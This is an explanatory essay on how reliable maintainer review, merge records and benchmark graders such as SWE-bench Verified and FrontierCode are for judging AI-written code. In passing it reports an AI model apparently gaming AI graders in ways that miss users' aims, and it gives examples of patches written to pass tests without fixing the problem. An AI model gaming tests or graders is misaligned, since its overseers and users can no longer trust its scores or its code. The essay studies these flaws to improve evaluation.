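# How reliable is human code review as the standard for judging AI-written code?

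## What code review decides and why benchmark scores are compared with it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program, usually before the change takes effect. On hosting sites such as GitHub, the author submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer, a person with authority to accept or refuse changes to the project, decides whether to merge it into the main version. Many pull requests now come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a repository (a project's stored code and its history), edit the code and submit a change largely on their own. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) draws on AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five such agents.

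Benchmarks usually score these agents with an automated grader, a program that marks each change as passed or failed, typically by running a set of tests. Running tests costs little and needs no expert, but tests check only what their writers thought to include. Some researchers therefore compare the scores with maintainers' judgments about whether they would accept the same changes. The value of this comparison depends on how reliable those judgments are, and code review developed for purposes other than measurement.

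### One pull request, from submission to merge

Suppose a Python library has a function that averages a list of numbers and crashes when the list is empty. A user reports the crash in an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. A contributor, human or agent, edits the function and opens a pull request with a short description and a diff, which shows what changed line by line. A reviewer reads the diff and comments that the library already has a helper for empty input. The contributor switches to the helper and submits again. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) call each cycle of submission and review a review round. A change needs at least one round, and there is no upper limit. Eventually someone merges the pull request or closes it without merging.

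A reviewer on GitHub can comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Anyone who can read the repository can do this, so a stranger can approve a change on a public project. However, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a project that requires reviews counts only approvals from people with write or administrator permission. A request for changes is only informational unless the project has turned on a rule that makes it binding, in which case the same reviewer must later approve. Owners and administrators can merge without any approval. People cannot approve pull requests they opened themselves, and a person who assigned GitHub's Copilot agent to an issue cannot approve the pull request Copilot opens for it.

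Other tools divide the authority differently. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) watched ten developers at a multinational software company think aloud through 34 reviews in Gerrit, where reviewers vote from −2 to +2. The team required a total of +2 before a merge. A −2 in effect blocked the change, and a +1 meant that the reviewer approved but wanted somebody else to look too, an answer that a yes-or-no question doesn't allow. Google describes its own process as having three separate approvals: a fellow engineer confirms that the code does what the author claims and that others can understand it, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and an engineer with a company qualification in the programming language checks style and good practice. One person usually gives all three.

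Heander and colleagues describe the reviewer's thinking as an orientation phase, in which the reviewer works out what the change is for, followed by a repeated cycle of understanding a piece of it, assessing it, and deciding whether to accept, reject, comment or look for more information. They compare this to how experienced people decide under time pressure, by taking the first option that looks good enough. Reviews tend to be fast. Heander and colleagues cite a median time from submission to acceptance of under 24 hours in eight large open-source projects and under four hours at Google, including time when nobody was reading the change.

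A recorded review may also have involved no person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines agent-written pull requests in popular AIDev repositories. Of those with any recorded review, 58.77% had comments only from AI reviewers (AI systems that read a proposed change and report problems in it) and 10.14% only from humans, which leaves about 31% with comments from both. Maintainers may also read a change without leaving a record, so these figures undercount human attention by an unknown amount.

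### What reviewers look for

Developers mostly say they review code to find bugs. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found this at Microsoft, but also found that the reviews were less about defects than people expected.

Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to practise code review and found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a Java toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a molecular-dynamics package written mostly in C. For each sampled task, they compared the code first submitted with the code finally accepted, and classified more than 1,400 alterations by hand. An alteration was functional if it changed what the software does. Otherwise it concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can read the code and build on it later.

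About 75% of the alterations concerned maintainability and 25% function. The maintainability share was 81% in a random selection of ConQAT tasks, 75% in ConQAT's most recent tasks and 69% in GROMACS. Code comments (notes in the code for human readers) were the largest category at about 20%, and renaming variables, functions and the like made up another 10%. The researchers counted alterations that fitted both classes as functional, so the maintainability share is, if anything, too low. Earlier studies of university and industrial software found the same 75:25 split.

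The ratio counts alterations without weighing their importance, and correcting one formula can matter more than improving forty variable names. It also comes from comparing submitted code with accepted code, which is weak evidence about why reviewers reject a change outright. Still, it fits Google's account of its own reviews, where checking correctness matters less than making sure other engineers will understand the change as the codebase grows. The owner of a directory asks whether the team has the expertise to maintain the new code. Google also encourages reviewers to approve a change that improves the codebase rather than wait for a perfect one, so accepted code can still have faults.

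Agent-written code may draw a different mix of review comments, but the studies are hard to compare. Haider and Zimmermann used a language model to sort 19,007 review comments on agent-written pull requests into twelve themes. The most common were core functionality and logic (38.5%), restructuring and simplification (14%), documentation (11.4%), style (10.3%) and requests to undo something (10%). Function appears to get more attention here than Beller and colleagues found, but they counted alterations rather than comments, and Haider and Zimmermann's largest category also includes feature development. Haider and Zimmermann also give no separate figure for human reviewers, which could matter a good deal because *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* attributes 71.58% of the comments in its own AIDev sample to agents.

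Human and AI reviewers comment on different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations across 300 GitHub projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what the author had intended, discussed tests and explained the project's practices. They exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code.

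### How a benchmark grades a patch

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most often serves in these comparisons, replaces all of this with tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe how it works. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a pull request that the maintainers of one of twelve popular Python projects really merged. The agent receives the code as it stood before that merge, together with the text of the issue. It does not receive the golden patch, which is the original human-written change that the project merged, or the tests that came with it. Once the agent has produced its own patch (the set of edits that makes up its change), the grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

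- Fail-to-Pass tests, which failed because of the bug and should pass once someone has fixed it.
- Pass-to-Pass tests, which passed before and should go on passing.

The patch passes if every test in both groups passes, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks on which that happens.

In the averaging example, suppose the Fail-to-Pass test calls the function with an empty list and expects zero. One agent writes a patch that returns zero whenever anything goes wrong. The patch passes, but it also makes the function silently return zero for a list that contains a stray word, where the old version would have stopped with an error. Another agent fixes the bug correctly in sixty lines that duplicate the existing helper. That patch passes too, but a maintainer who has to look after those sixty lines may well reject it. A third agent decides that an empty list has no average and raises a clear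 error message. Its patch fails, although the issue didn't specify which behaviour the maintainers wanted.

The first problem occurs in practice. The benchmark runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' whole test suites and found that some passing patches had broken something elsewhere. The whole suite can also miss bugs. Writing more tests only partly helps, because tests that follow the golden patch too closely will fail any solution that takes a different approach, and tests of behaviour can't detect the sixty redundant lines.

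### Ground truth, reference standards and two kinds of error

Brand and Denain write that the golden patch and the tests serve to establish a "ground truth". This common usage conflates ground truth with a reference standard. Ground truth is whether the change actually does its job, breaks nothing else and leaves the code in a state acceptable to the project. Nobody can observe this directly, and a bug may surface two years after the merge or never. A reference standard is the judgment that a researcher treats as correct when scoring another measure, whether or not it is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses maintainers' judgments this way. Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) defines a false negative as the grader failing a patch that a maintainer would merge, which assumes that the maintainer is right.

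The maintainer's verdict can be assessed for reliability and validity. It is reliable if another reviewer, or the same one next month, would reach the same verdict, and valid if it is correct. Beller and colleagues touch on reliability when they call "change" a more accurate word than "fix" for what review produces, because what one reviewer regards as an improvement, another may not.

Reliability sets a limit on validity. If each patch has one right answer and two reviewers give opposite verdicts on 20 of 100 patches, one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so they average at least 10 errors each. Agreement doesn't guarantee that reviewers are right, because two who both skim the error handling can agree and miss the same bugs. Validity also depends on the question being asked. A maintainer's verdict comes close to settling whether the project would take a patch, but it is only one piece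 of evidence about whether the patch contains a security hole.

A wrong verdict can go either way. In a false acceptance, a reviewer or grader passes a change that should have been refused. In a false rejection, a reviewer or grader refuses a change that should have been passed. Here are 100 invented patches for which, unrealistically, the ground truth is known:

| | Should be merged | Should be refused | Total |
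|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 48 | 10 (false acceptances) | 58 |
| Reviewer refuses | 12 (false rejections) | 30 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The reviewer rejects 12 of the 60 good patches, a false rejection rate of 20%, and accepts 10 of the 40 bad ones, a false acceptance rate of 25%. The two errors nearly cancel, so the overall acceptance rate is 58%, close to the 60% of patches that are good. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate would think the reviewer was excellent, even though 22 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

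If this reviewer is the reference standard, a perfect automated grader that passes exactly the 60 good patches will appear to make 12 false acceptances (the good patches the reviewer rejected) and 10 false rejections (the bad patches the reviewer accepted). It will appear to be wrong 22% of the time even though it made no mistakes. A gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is therefore ambiguous until someone has measured the maintainers' own errors.

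### What rests on the standard

Benchmark scores are compared with code review most visibly to test the claim that agents are useful. METR asked whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of the issues that real projects face. It found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches by agents from 2024 and 2025, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Those agents had one attempt each and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they can do. The result does affect how much a forecaster should rely on the raw score.

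OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the benchmark became a standard metric in the releases of leading models. It also calls tracking coding capabilities an important part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models. OpenAI now regards the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Changing the tasks still leaves open how much a pass matters to the people who would have to merge the code.

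Review verdicts can also become training data. Haider and Zimmermann suggest, as future work, turning the failures that reviewers identify into datasets for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. If a developer did this with the 100 verdicts in the table, 10 of the 58 examples labelled good would be bad code, and 12 of the 42 labelled bad would be good code. Collecting more verdicts helps if the errors are random, but not if they lean one way. For example, if a reviewer never opens the error-handling code, training a model on that reviewer's verdicts does not push it to get error handling right.

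## Choosing which human judgment to use as the standard

The sixty-line patch from the averaging example fixes the bug correctly but duplicates a helper that the library already has. A researcher can get a human verdict on it from three sources. A panel of maintainers can read the patch and say whether they would merge it. If a maintainer has already written a rubric for the task (a list of criteria, usually weighted), the researcher can check the patch against it. If an agent submitted the patch to the real project, the researcher can consult the merge record, which shows which pull requests the project merged and which it closed.

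The panel, the rubric and the merge record can easily disagree. A panelist who knows the library will probably object to the duplication. The rubric will cover it only if its author anticipated it. A merge might mean that a maintainer read all sixty lines and didn't mind the duplication, or only that the tests passed and somebody merged the code.

### Asking a panel

The main reason to use a panel is that it gives the researcher control over the review. The researcher can ensure that someone reads every patch and that every reader answers the same question, and can hide who wrote the code or give one patch to two people. METR's comparison with SWE-bench Verified used a panel of this kind. Panel members can also judge solutions that nobody anticipated, such as the third agent's decision to raise an error when the list is empty.

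An agent's acceptance rate depends heavily on how the question to reviewers is worded. "Would you merge this as it stands?" groups a patch with one badly named variable together with a patch that deletes user data. "Would you merge this after one round of comments?" will get more yeses and is closer to how projects work. Suppose a panel would accept 40 of 100 patches as they are, accept another 25 after a small correction, and reject the remaining 35. The agent's acceptance rate is 40% on the first question and 65% on the second, though the reviewers' opinions of the code are the same. The 40% figure is the relevant one for an agent that works unattended, while the 65% figure is more informative about an agent whose work somebody will correct. It takes little effort to ask both questions, and to ask the reason for each refusal so that incorrect code can be distinguished from code that doesn't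 follow the project's conventions.

A panel also judges code under somewhat artificial conditions. Its members don't have to maintain the code afterwards, which could make them lenient, and they lose nothing by rejecting a useful fix, which could make them harsh. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

A panel's verdicts apply only to the patches it read, so reviewers must read a new set of patches for each new model. A rubric takes more work at the start but much less afterwards.

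### Writing the judgment down in advance

FrontierCode is the most elaborate attempt so far to put maintainers' judgment into a rubric. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched the benchmark in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than twenty maintainers of those repositories wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each, or at least 6,000 hours in total.

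The rubric saves time only if it grades enough patches. If a panel member needs half an hour per patch (an invented figure), 40 hours of panel time covers 80 patches for one task. Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before it answers. A model with four such settings produces 20 patches per task, so four models produce 80. Beyond that, the rubric takes less time than the panel, and anyone who has it can also use it to grade next year's models.

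The maintainers picked the tasks by hand, some from chains of several pull requests and some from freeform requests. The instructions consist of a short description of the job and the project's general guidelines on tests and style. They are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends in place of SWE-bench Verified. The agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

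FrontierCode then grades the patch along six axes:

| Axis | What it covers | How the grading works |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Whether the patch solves the problem | Tests that the agent has not seen; for open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to the patch |
| Regression safety | Whether anything that worked has broken | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | The project's build, formatting and style checks | Commands that must finish without an error |
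| Test correctness | Whether the agent's own tests capture the intended behaviour | The agent's tests run on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Whether the patch touches only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model's check |
| Code quality | Conventions, design and readability | A language model reads the diff and gives a score, which must reach a threshold |

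Each criterion in the rubric is either a blocker, which a maintainer would require a patch to meet before merging it, or a non-blocker, which covers matters such as style and readability that would not necessarily prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of the whole rubric that it satisfies.

The benchmark therefore has a pass rate and a separate score. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Three attempts fail a blocker, and the other two earn 90% and 70% of the weight. The pass rate is 40%, but the score is (0 + 0 + 0 + 90 + 70) / 5 = 32%. The score can never exceed the pass rate from the same runs, because a passing attempt earns at most 100%. Readers who treat a FrontierCode score as the share of patches a maintainer would merge will underestimate that share, at least as judged by the rubric.

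In this design, a maintainer first decides what matters, and programs and language models then apply those criteria without consulting anyone. A language model can misapply a sensible criterion, which is a source of error that a panel doesn't have. An agent may also learn to write code that such graders score highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems to him very good at satisfying AI graders in ways that may not match what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, without measurements, but it is the failure to expect when a model grades code quality. Lu and colleagues don't say what share of the criteria a language model grades.

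The checks that run as ordinary programs have gaps as well. Requiring the agent's tests to fail on the old code exposes tests that check nothing. But when the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing about what the function does. Adapting the tests to the patch prevents a good solution from failing because it named something differently. But the tool that does this can alter the tests or the application code, and if it alters too much, it could hide a real fault.

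### A patch that works and still fails

One FrontierCode task shows how much depends on the choice of blockers. Warnings were scattered through the code of jsonschema, a C++ project, and the task is to route them all through a new helper called `LOG_WARNING()`. The helper must add the prefix "warning:" to each message and print it to standard error (the channel programs use for diagnostic messages), whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.

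The difficulty is in warnings that run over several lines. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the helper. In simplified form:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model at launch, consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, and for now the helper prints there too. Both versions print the same text to the same place, so no test of the program's current output can distinguish them.

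The maintainer objects that the second version will cause problems when the code changes. The helper exists so that people can change how warnings are handled in one place. If somebody later changes it to send warnings to a log file, the first version will send the whole message there, but the second will send only the opening line and keep printing the rest on the screen, without the words that explain it.

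The objection is a good one, but it is less clear that it should be a blocker. A patch that satisfies 95% of the rubric by weight and fails only this criterion scores zero, though it would have scored 95% if the author had marked the criterion as a non-blocker. In an ordinary review, many maintainers would leave a comment, the contributor would fix the problem in two minutes, and the patch would be merged. FrontierCode has no second round, so a patch that needs a small change gets the same score as one the maintainer would refuse outright. Another maintainer of jsonschema might well have classified the criterion differently, and readers can't tell from the launch post.

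### Attempts to cheat the rubric

Cognition put work into finding bad criteria. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author has to try to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. In the averaging example, the author might submit the patch that returns zero on any error. If it passes, the rubric needs another criterion. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Cognition calls this a hack report, and it also has Devin look for exploits.

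The author then writes four more solutions, meant to receive different scores between 0 and 100%, to test whether the rubric separates mediocre work from good. A senior contributor reviews the task over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher does a final review. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

This is more than most benchmark makers do, and anyone writing a rubric could easily copy the hack report. But the report covers only what the rubric's author thinks to try. One passing alternative solution shows that the rubric accepts two approaches, but an agent may find a third that the author didn't consider. An author who overlooked a flaw when writing the criteria may also overlook it when attacking them, which is presumably why Cognition brings in Devin and other people.

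### The missing evidence for FrontierCode

Lu and colleagues write that any pull request meeting the criteria would be approved. To test this, Cognition could show some passing and failing patches to other maintainers of the same repositories, or ask a second maintainer to sort the criteria into blockers and non-blockers without seeing the first one's answers. The launch post gives no figure for agreement between maintainers. Without one, each task's rubric reflects only what one expert and a few reviewers at the benchmark agreed on, and it could be stricter or looser than the project is in practice.

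The post gives an accuracy figure of 81% but uses it for two different claims. It first says that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, where a false positive is a wrong solution that passes (a false acceptance). It later says that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", which would also count correct solutions that fail.

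These two claims differ greatly. Suppose a rival benchmark makes 100 false acceptances and 100 false rejections on a set of patches. Cutting only the false acceptances by 81% leaves 19 + 100 = 119 errors, a reduction of about 40%. Cutting all errors by 81% leaves 38. Both claims could be true if the two kinds of error fell equally, but the post doesn't say that they did. It attributes the figure to an analysis of agents' trajectories (the records of what they did while working on a task), but doesn't say who decided which verdicts were wrong. This is a serious omission, because a misclassification rate always needs some other judgment to count as right.

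Cognition also has a commercial interest, because it sells an agent. It chose the tasks, ran the models and published the rankings. It keeps the tasks private so that they don't leak into training data, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from inspecting the rubrics. The rankings don't look like crude self-promotion, since Cognition's own model, SWE-2, is well below the leaders. A subtler bias is harder to rule out, such as one towards the kinds of work that Cognition already designs its products around.

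No outside body has yet vouched for the benchmark. The page *FrontierCode 1.1*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, carries the label "Not enough info" without defining it. The label may be part of the benchmark auditing initiative that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Taken literally, it is neither an endorsement nor a criticism. The scores that Epoch AI displays come from Cognition's own leaderboard, so they aren't an independent replication.

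### What happened when the rubric got stricter

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Later models did much better, and Cognition replaced the benchmark within five months. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, gives these scores for the new version and the one before it, with each model at its best reasoning effort:

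| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

OpenAI has since released its GPT-6.2 models and, according to thezvi, included FrontierCode 2.0 in the launch charts, so the ranking of the top models may have changed.

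The leaders lost about ten points between versions, while SWE-2 lost 26 and fell from third place to sixth. Several things changed at once. The new tasks come from 55% more repositories, the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blockers. Cognition also lists "higher mergeability standards" among the improvements.

That phrase fits poorly with the aim of measuring what maintainers would merge. Maintainers set the standard for their own projects, so a benchmark with a higher standard measures something else, perhaps what a very careful maintainer ought to want. One of the new criteria requires the agent to fix every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one. Users would welcome that, but a busy maintainer might merge the single fix and open another issue for the rest, in line with Google's advice not to hold out for perfection.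 Some of the extra blockers will reflect bigger tasks, where more can go wrong, and the published scores don't separate this effect from that of the stricter criteria.

A rubric is a good choice for comparing many models on the same tasks, especially if its makers report how often independent maintainers agree with it. It is a weaker basis for claiming that a project would merge 45% of a model's work.

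Cognition also reports that its audits found problems in code that the maintainers of well-known projects had accepted and merged. In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the merged pull request in 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Some of the differences may exist only because the task departs from the original request. But the company says that its checks frequently found subtle edge cases in solutions taken from the projects, and in one instance an agent found a security vulnerability in the project's own implementation. Cognition confirmed the vulnerability by human review and reported it to the maintainers.

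### Looking up what the project did

The merge record contains hundreds of thousands of real decisions, available for free, by people who had to deal with the results. Neither a panel nor a rubric can match this. Nearly all the research on merge decisions about agent-written code uses the AIDev dataset.

According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents' work by the agents' own accounts, labels that their platforms attach to pull requests, and traces in the commit data (a commit is a saved set of edits). It misses agent-generated code that people submitted under their own names without such a trace. The full dataset also lacks much of the review detail, so most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough sign of popularity). According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token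 Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), curation removes abandoned projects and projects with a single author. Removing single-author projects matters here because the person who asked the agent for a change also accepts it.

OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests (65%) and Claude Code wrote 459, so an overall merge rate for agents in this subset mostly reflects Codex.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) uses two timestamps to classify each pull request's outcome. A pull request counts as merged if it has a merge time, closed without merging if it has only a closing time, and open if it has neither. The timestamps don't show why a pull request was closed or merged. A maintainer may close a sound pull request because somebody else fixed the bug first or because the project dropped the feature. If a maintainer copies the change in by hand and closes the pull request,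 it counts as closed without merging even though the project accepted the code. A merge is also weak evidence about what the agent first submitted, because the final version may include corrections that reviewers asked for or made themselves.

AIDev also does not distinguish agents that acted on their own from agents that a person set to work, which makes it harder to compare merge rates between agents. With GitHub's Copilot, a maintainer assigns an issue to the agent, so the project has asked for the resulting pull request. Maintainers may be more willing to merge it than an unsolicited pull request from a stranger's agent, so a higher merge rate for Copilot would not necessarily mean that its code was better.

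### How many of these pull requests did anyone examine?

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. Data in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) give a much lower figure. Among the 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in that study (6,774 merged, 4,274 not), all from repositories with at least 500 stars, about 11% (1,249) had no human comment.

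Differences in what the two studies sampled and counted probably explain some of the gap between 61% and 11%. The second study covers only closed pull requests in more popular projects, which probably get more attention. It also counts any human comment, and writing a comment is much easier than filing a review. A comment such as "Please fix the failing build" counts even if its author read none of the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* separates comments that steer an agent and comments about automation from other human review, because people who work with agents use some of their comments to give instructions. Counting comments or reviews can also miss human review, since some maintainers read a change without leaving any record.

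The 61.4% probably overstates the share of pull requests that nobody examined, because it includes those that someone read without commenting. The 11% probably understates that share, even for the popular projects it covers, because it leaves out pull requests whose only human comments were instructions.

AI agents do much of the recorded code review. As the previous section reported, AI reviewers were the only commenters on more than half of the reviewed pull requests in popular AIDev repositories. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has already overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. If a maintainer merges whenever the AI reviewer raises no objection, the merge record reflects the AI reviewer's opinion. A researcher who used that record to check an automated grader would be treating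 an AI's judgment as the human standard.

### The submitter's part in a merge

Whether a pull request is merged can also depend on who submitted it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) models the merge outcomes of agents' pull requests alongside 6,618 by humans. Its candidate predictors include some that describe the submitter rather than the code, such as how many reviews the submitter has done before, how many followers they have, and whether they follow the person who closes the pull request.

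A link between such attributes and merging would not prove favouritism. People with a long history in a project tend to know its conventions, and they may write better instructions for an agent and discard its worst attempts before anyone else sees them. The merge record doesn't show whether their patches were merged for being better or because a maintainer approved a familiar colleague's work without much scrutiny. A panel can distinguish these explanations by judging the same patches without knowing who submitted them.

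The 33,596 pull requests in the curated subset also came from only 1,797 developers, an average of nearly 19 each. If one team chooses to merge everything its agent produces as long as the tests pass, that single decision can appear in the data as hundreds of merges. Statistical methods that treat each pull request as a separate judgment will then make the results look far more certain than they are. At a minimum, a researcher should check whether the result holds when each developer or repository counts once.

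The merge record is still the right source for some questions, such as what share of agents' pull requests projects accept. It measures that share directly, even if the projects decided carelessly. But a merge alone doesn't show that the code is good.

### Using merges as training labels

Developers of coding agents have a reason to treat the merge record as a judgment of code quality. They need many examples marked good or bad for training, and the record seems to supply them.

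In an invented set of 1,000 pull requests by agents, 600 contain good code and 400 contain bad code. Maintainers examine only half of them, and each half contains 300 good pull requests and 200 bad ones. In the half they examine, they make the same errors as the reviewer in the previous section's table, rejecting 20% of the good code and accepting 25% of the bad. They merge 90% of the other half without examining it and close the remaining 10% for reasons unrelated to quality.

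| | Good code merged | Bad code merged | All merges | Bad code as a share of merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined (500) | 240 | 50 | 290 | 17% |
| Never examined (500) | 270 | 180 | 450 | 40% |
| Total (1,000) | 510 | 230 | 740 | 31% |

Of the 740 examples labelled good, 230 are bad. In the half that nobody examined, 40% of the 450 merged pull requests are bad. That is the same share as before any were merged or closed, so those 450 labels contain no information about quality. Some of the "bad" labels are also wrong, since 90 of the 260 pull requests that the projects closed were good.

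With the same numbers, scoring automated graders against merge decisions ranks a grader that passes everything above a perfect one. The perfect grader passes the 600 good pull requests and fails the 400 bad ones, which matches the record on 510 merges and 170 closures, or 68% of the time. The grader that passes everything matches the record on all 740 merges, or 74% of the time.

The problem is worse if the unexamined half is not random. Suppose it came from familiar contributors and the examined half from newcomers. A model that learns to predict merging will give a familiar contributor's pull request a 90% chance and a newcomer's 58%, although the code is equally good on average. If a developer uses that prediction as a reward, training will favour whatever marks a pull request as coming from a familiar contributor. Removing the names helps, but the model can still infer familiarity from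 cues such as the style of the description or the part of the codebase being changed.

Keeping only the pull requests that a human examined lowers the share of bad code among the merges in the example from 31% to 17%, but it discards half the data. In AIDev, for the reasons above, nobody can reliably tell which pull requests those are. Maintainers may also choose to examine the larger and riskier changes, in which case the filtered set would provide less information about small ones. It may be a better use of limited money to have a panel judge a random sample of a few hundred merges, some with a review record and some without, and estimate how much bad code each group contains before training on either.

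Tracking code after it is merged gives another check on the reviewer's judgment. *Who Finishes the Job?* compares how often agents' merged pull requests are later fixed with a human baseline. It also cites Rahman and Shihab, who found that people change agents' code less often than human code, but that more of those changes are corrections. Code that nobody touches could be sound or neglected, so a merge that nobody examined shouldn't be labeled good just because no fix followed.

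A developer could train an agent on merged pull requests without having it predict merges, by rewarding it according to how closely its patch resembles the merged one. The maintainer's decision would then only determine which patches the agent imitates. In the averaging example, suppose nobody had read the patch that returns zero whenever anything goes wrong, and the project had merged it. An agent that reproduced that patch would get the full reward, while an agent that fixed the bug properly with different code would get less.

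The developer could instead run the tests that came with the merged pull request and reward a pass, much as SWE-bench Verified does. A correct fix would then no longer lose marks for being written differently from the merged code. But if nobody examined the pull request, its tests may also be wrong. For example, if a test wrongly expects zero for a list containing a stray word, an agent that handles the list correctly would be penalised.

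## Running a maintainer panel and correcting for good code it rejects

Maintainers on a panel read every patch, but they will still reject some good code and accept some bad code. METR's March 2026 study, the most careful panel of this kind so far, tried to measure how often maintainers reject good code. The researchers mixed the agents' patches with golden patches, which the projects had already merged, and had the maintainers review both in the same way. The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches, a share called the golden baseline, so they rejected almost a third of the code that their own projects had once merged. Any use of the panel's verdicts on agents' patches depends on how one interprets those rejections.

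### A smaller trial in 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a first attempt in which METR's staff, rather than maintainers, reviewed the code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues, 15 from stdlib-js (a large JavaScript library) and three from hypothesis (a Python testing tool). Each had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's solutions passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. The staff read one solution for each of 15 issues and found none that the project could merge without changes. They guessed that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

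The staff refused all 15 patches, but only four had passed the tests, so an automated grader would have rejected the other eleven too. Even if projects would merge half of all passing patches, four refusals in a row would happen one time in sixteen. All four also lacked adequate tests of their own, which was enough for a refusal under the study's rules. The staff knew that an agent had written every patch. They also reviewed no human patches in the same way, so we don't know how many of those they would have refused.

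### How the panel worked

For the 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Those projects are three of the twelve in SWE-bench Verified and supply 95 of its 500 issues. The agents' pass rates on those 95 issues were close to their rates on all 500, so the sample doesn't look unusually easy or hard. The maintainers earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which gave them a reason to review carefully.

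The agents' patches came from runs Epoch AI had already published of five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's automated grader and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 golden patches, a random half of those available.

The researchers deleted stray debugging files from the agents' patches and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository, set back to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers then reviewed on GitHub, as they normally would. Each patch had a single reviewer, and on scikit-learn chance decided which of the two it was. METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect, since the golden patches are public and agents have recognisable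 habits. (What blinding does to verdicts is a question for a later section.)

The review differed from an ordinary one in two ways. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that projects normally run on every new pull request, because it doesn't work on old copies of a repository. The researchers instead told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. Nobody had asked the agents to write tests, so the maintainers also had to overlook missing ones, which favours the agents.

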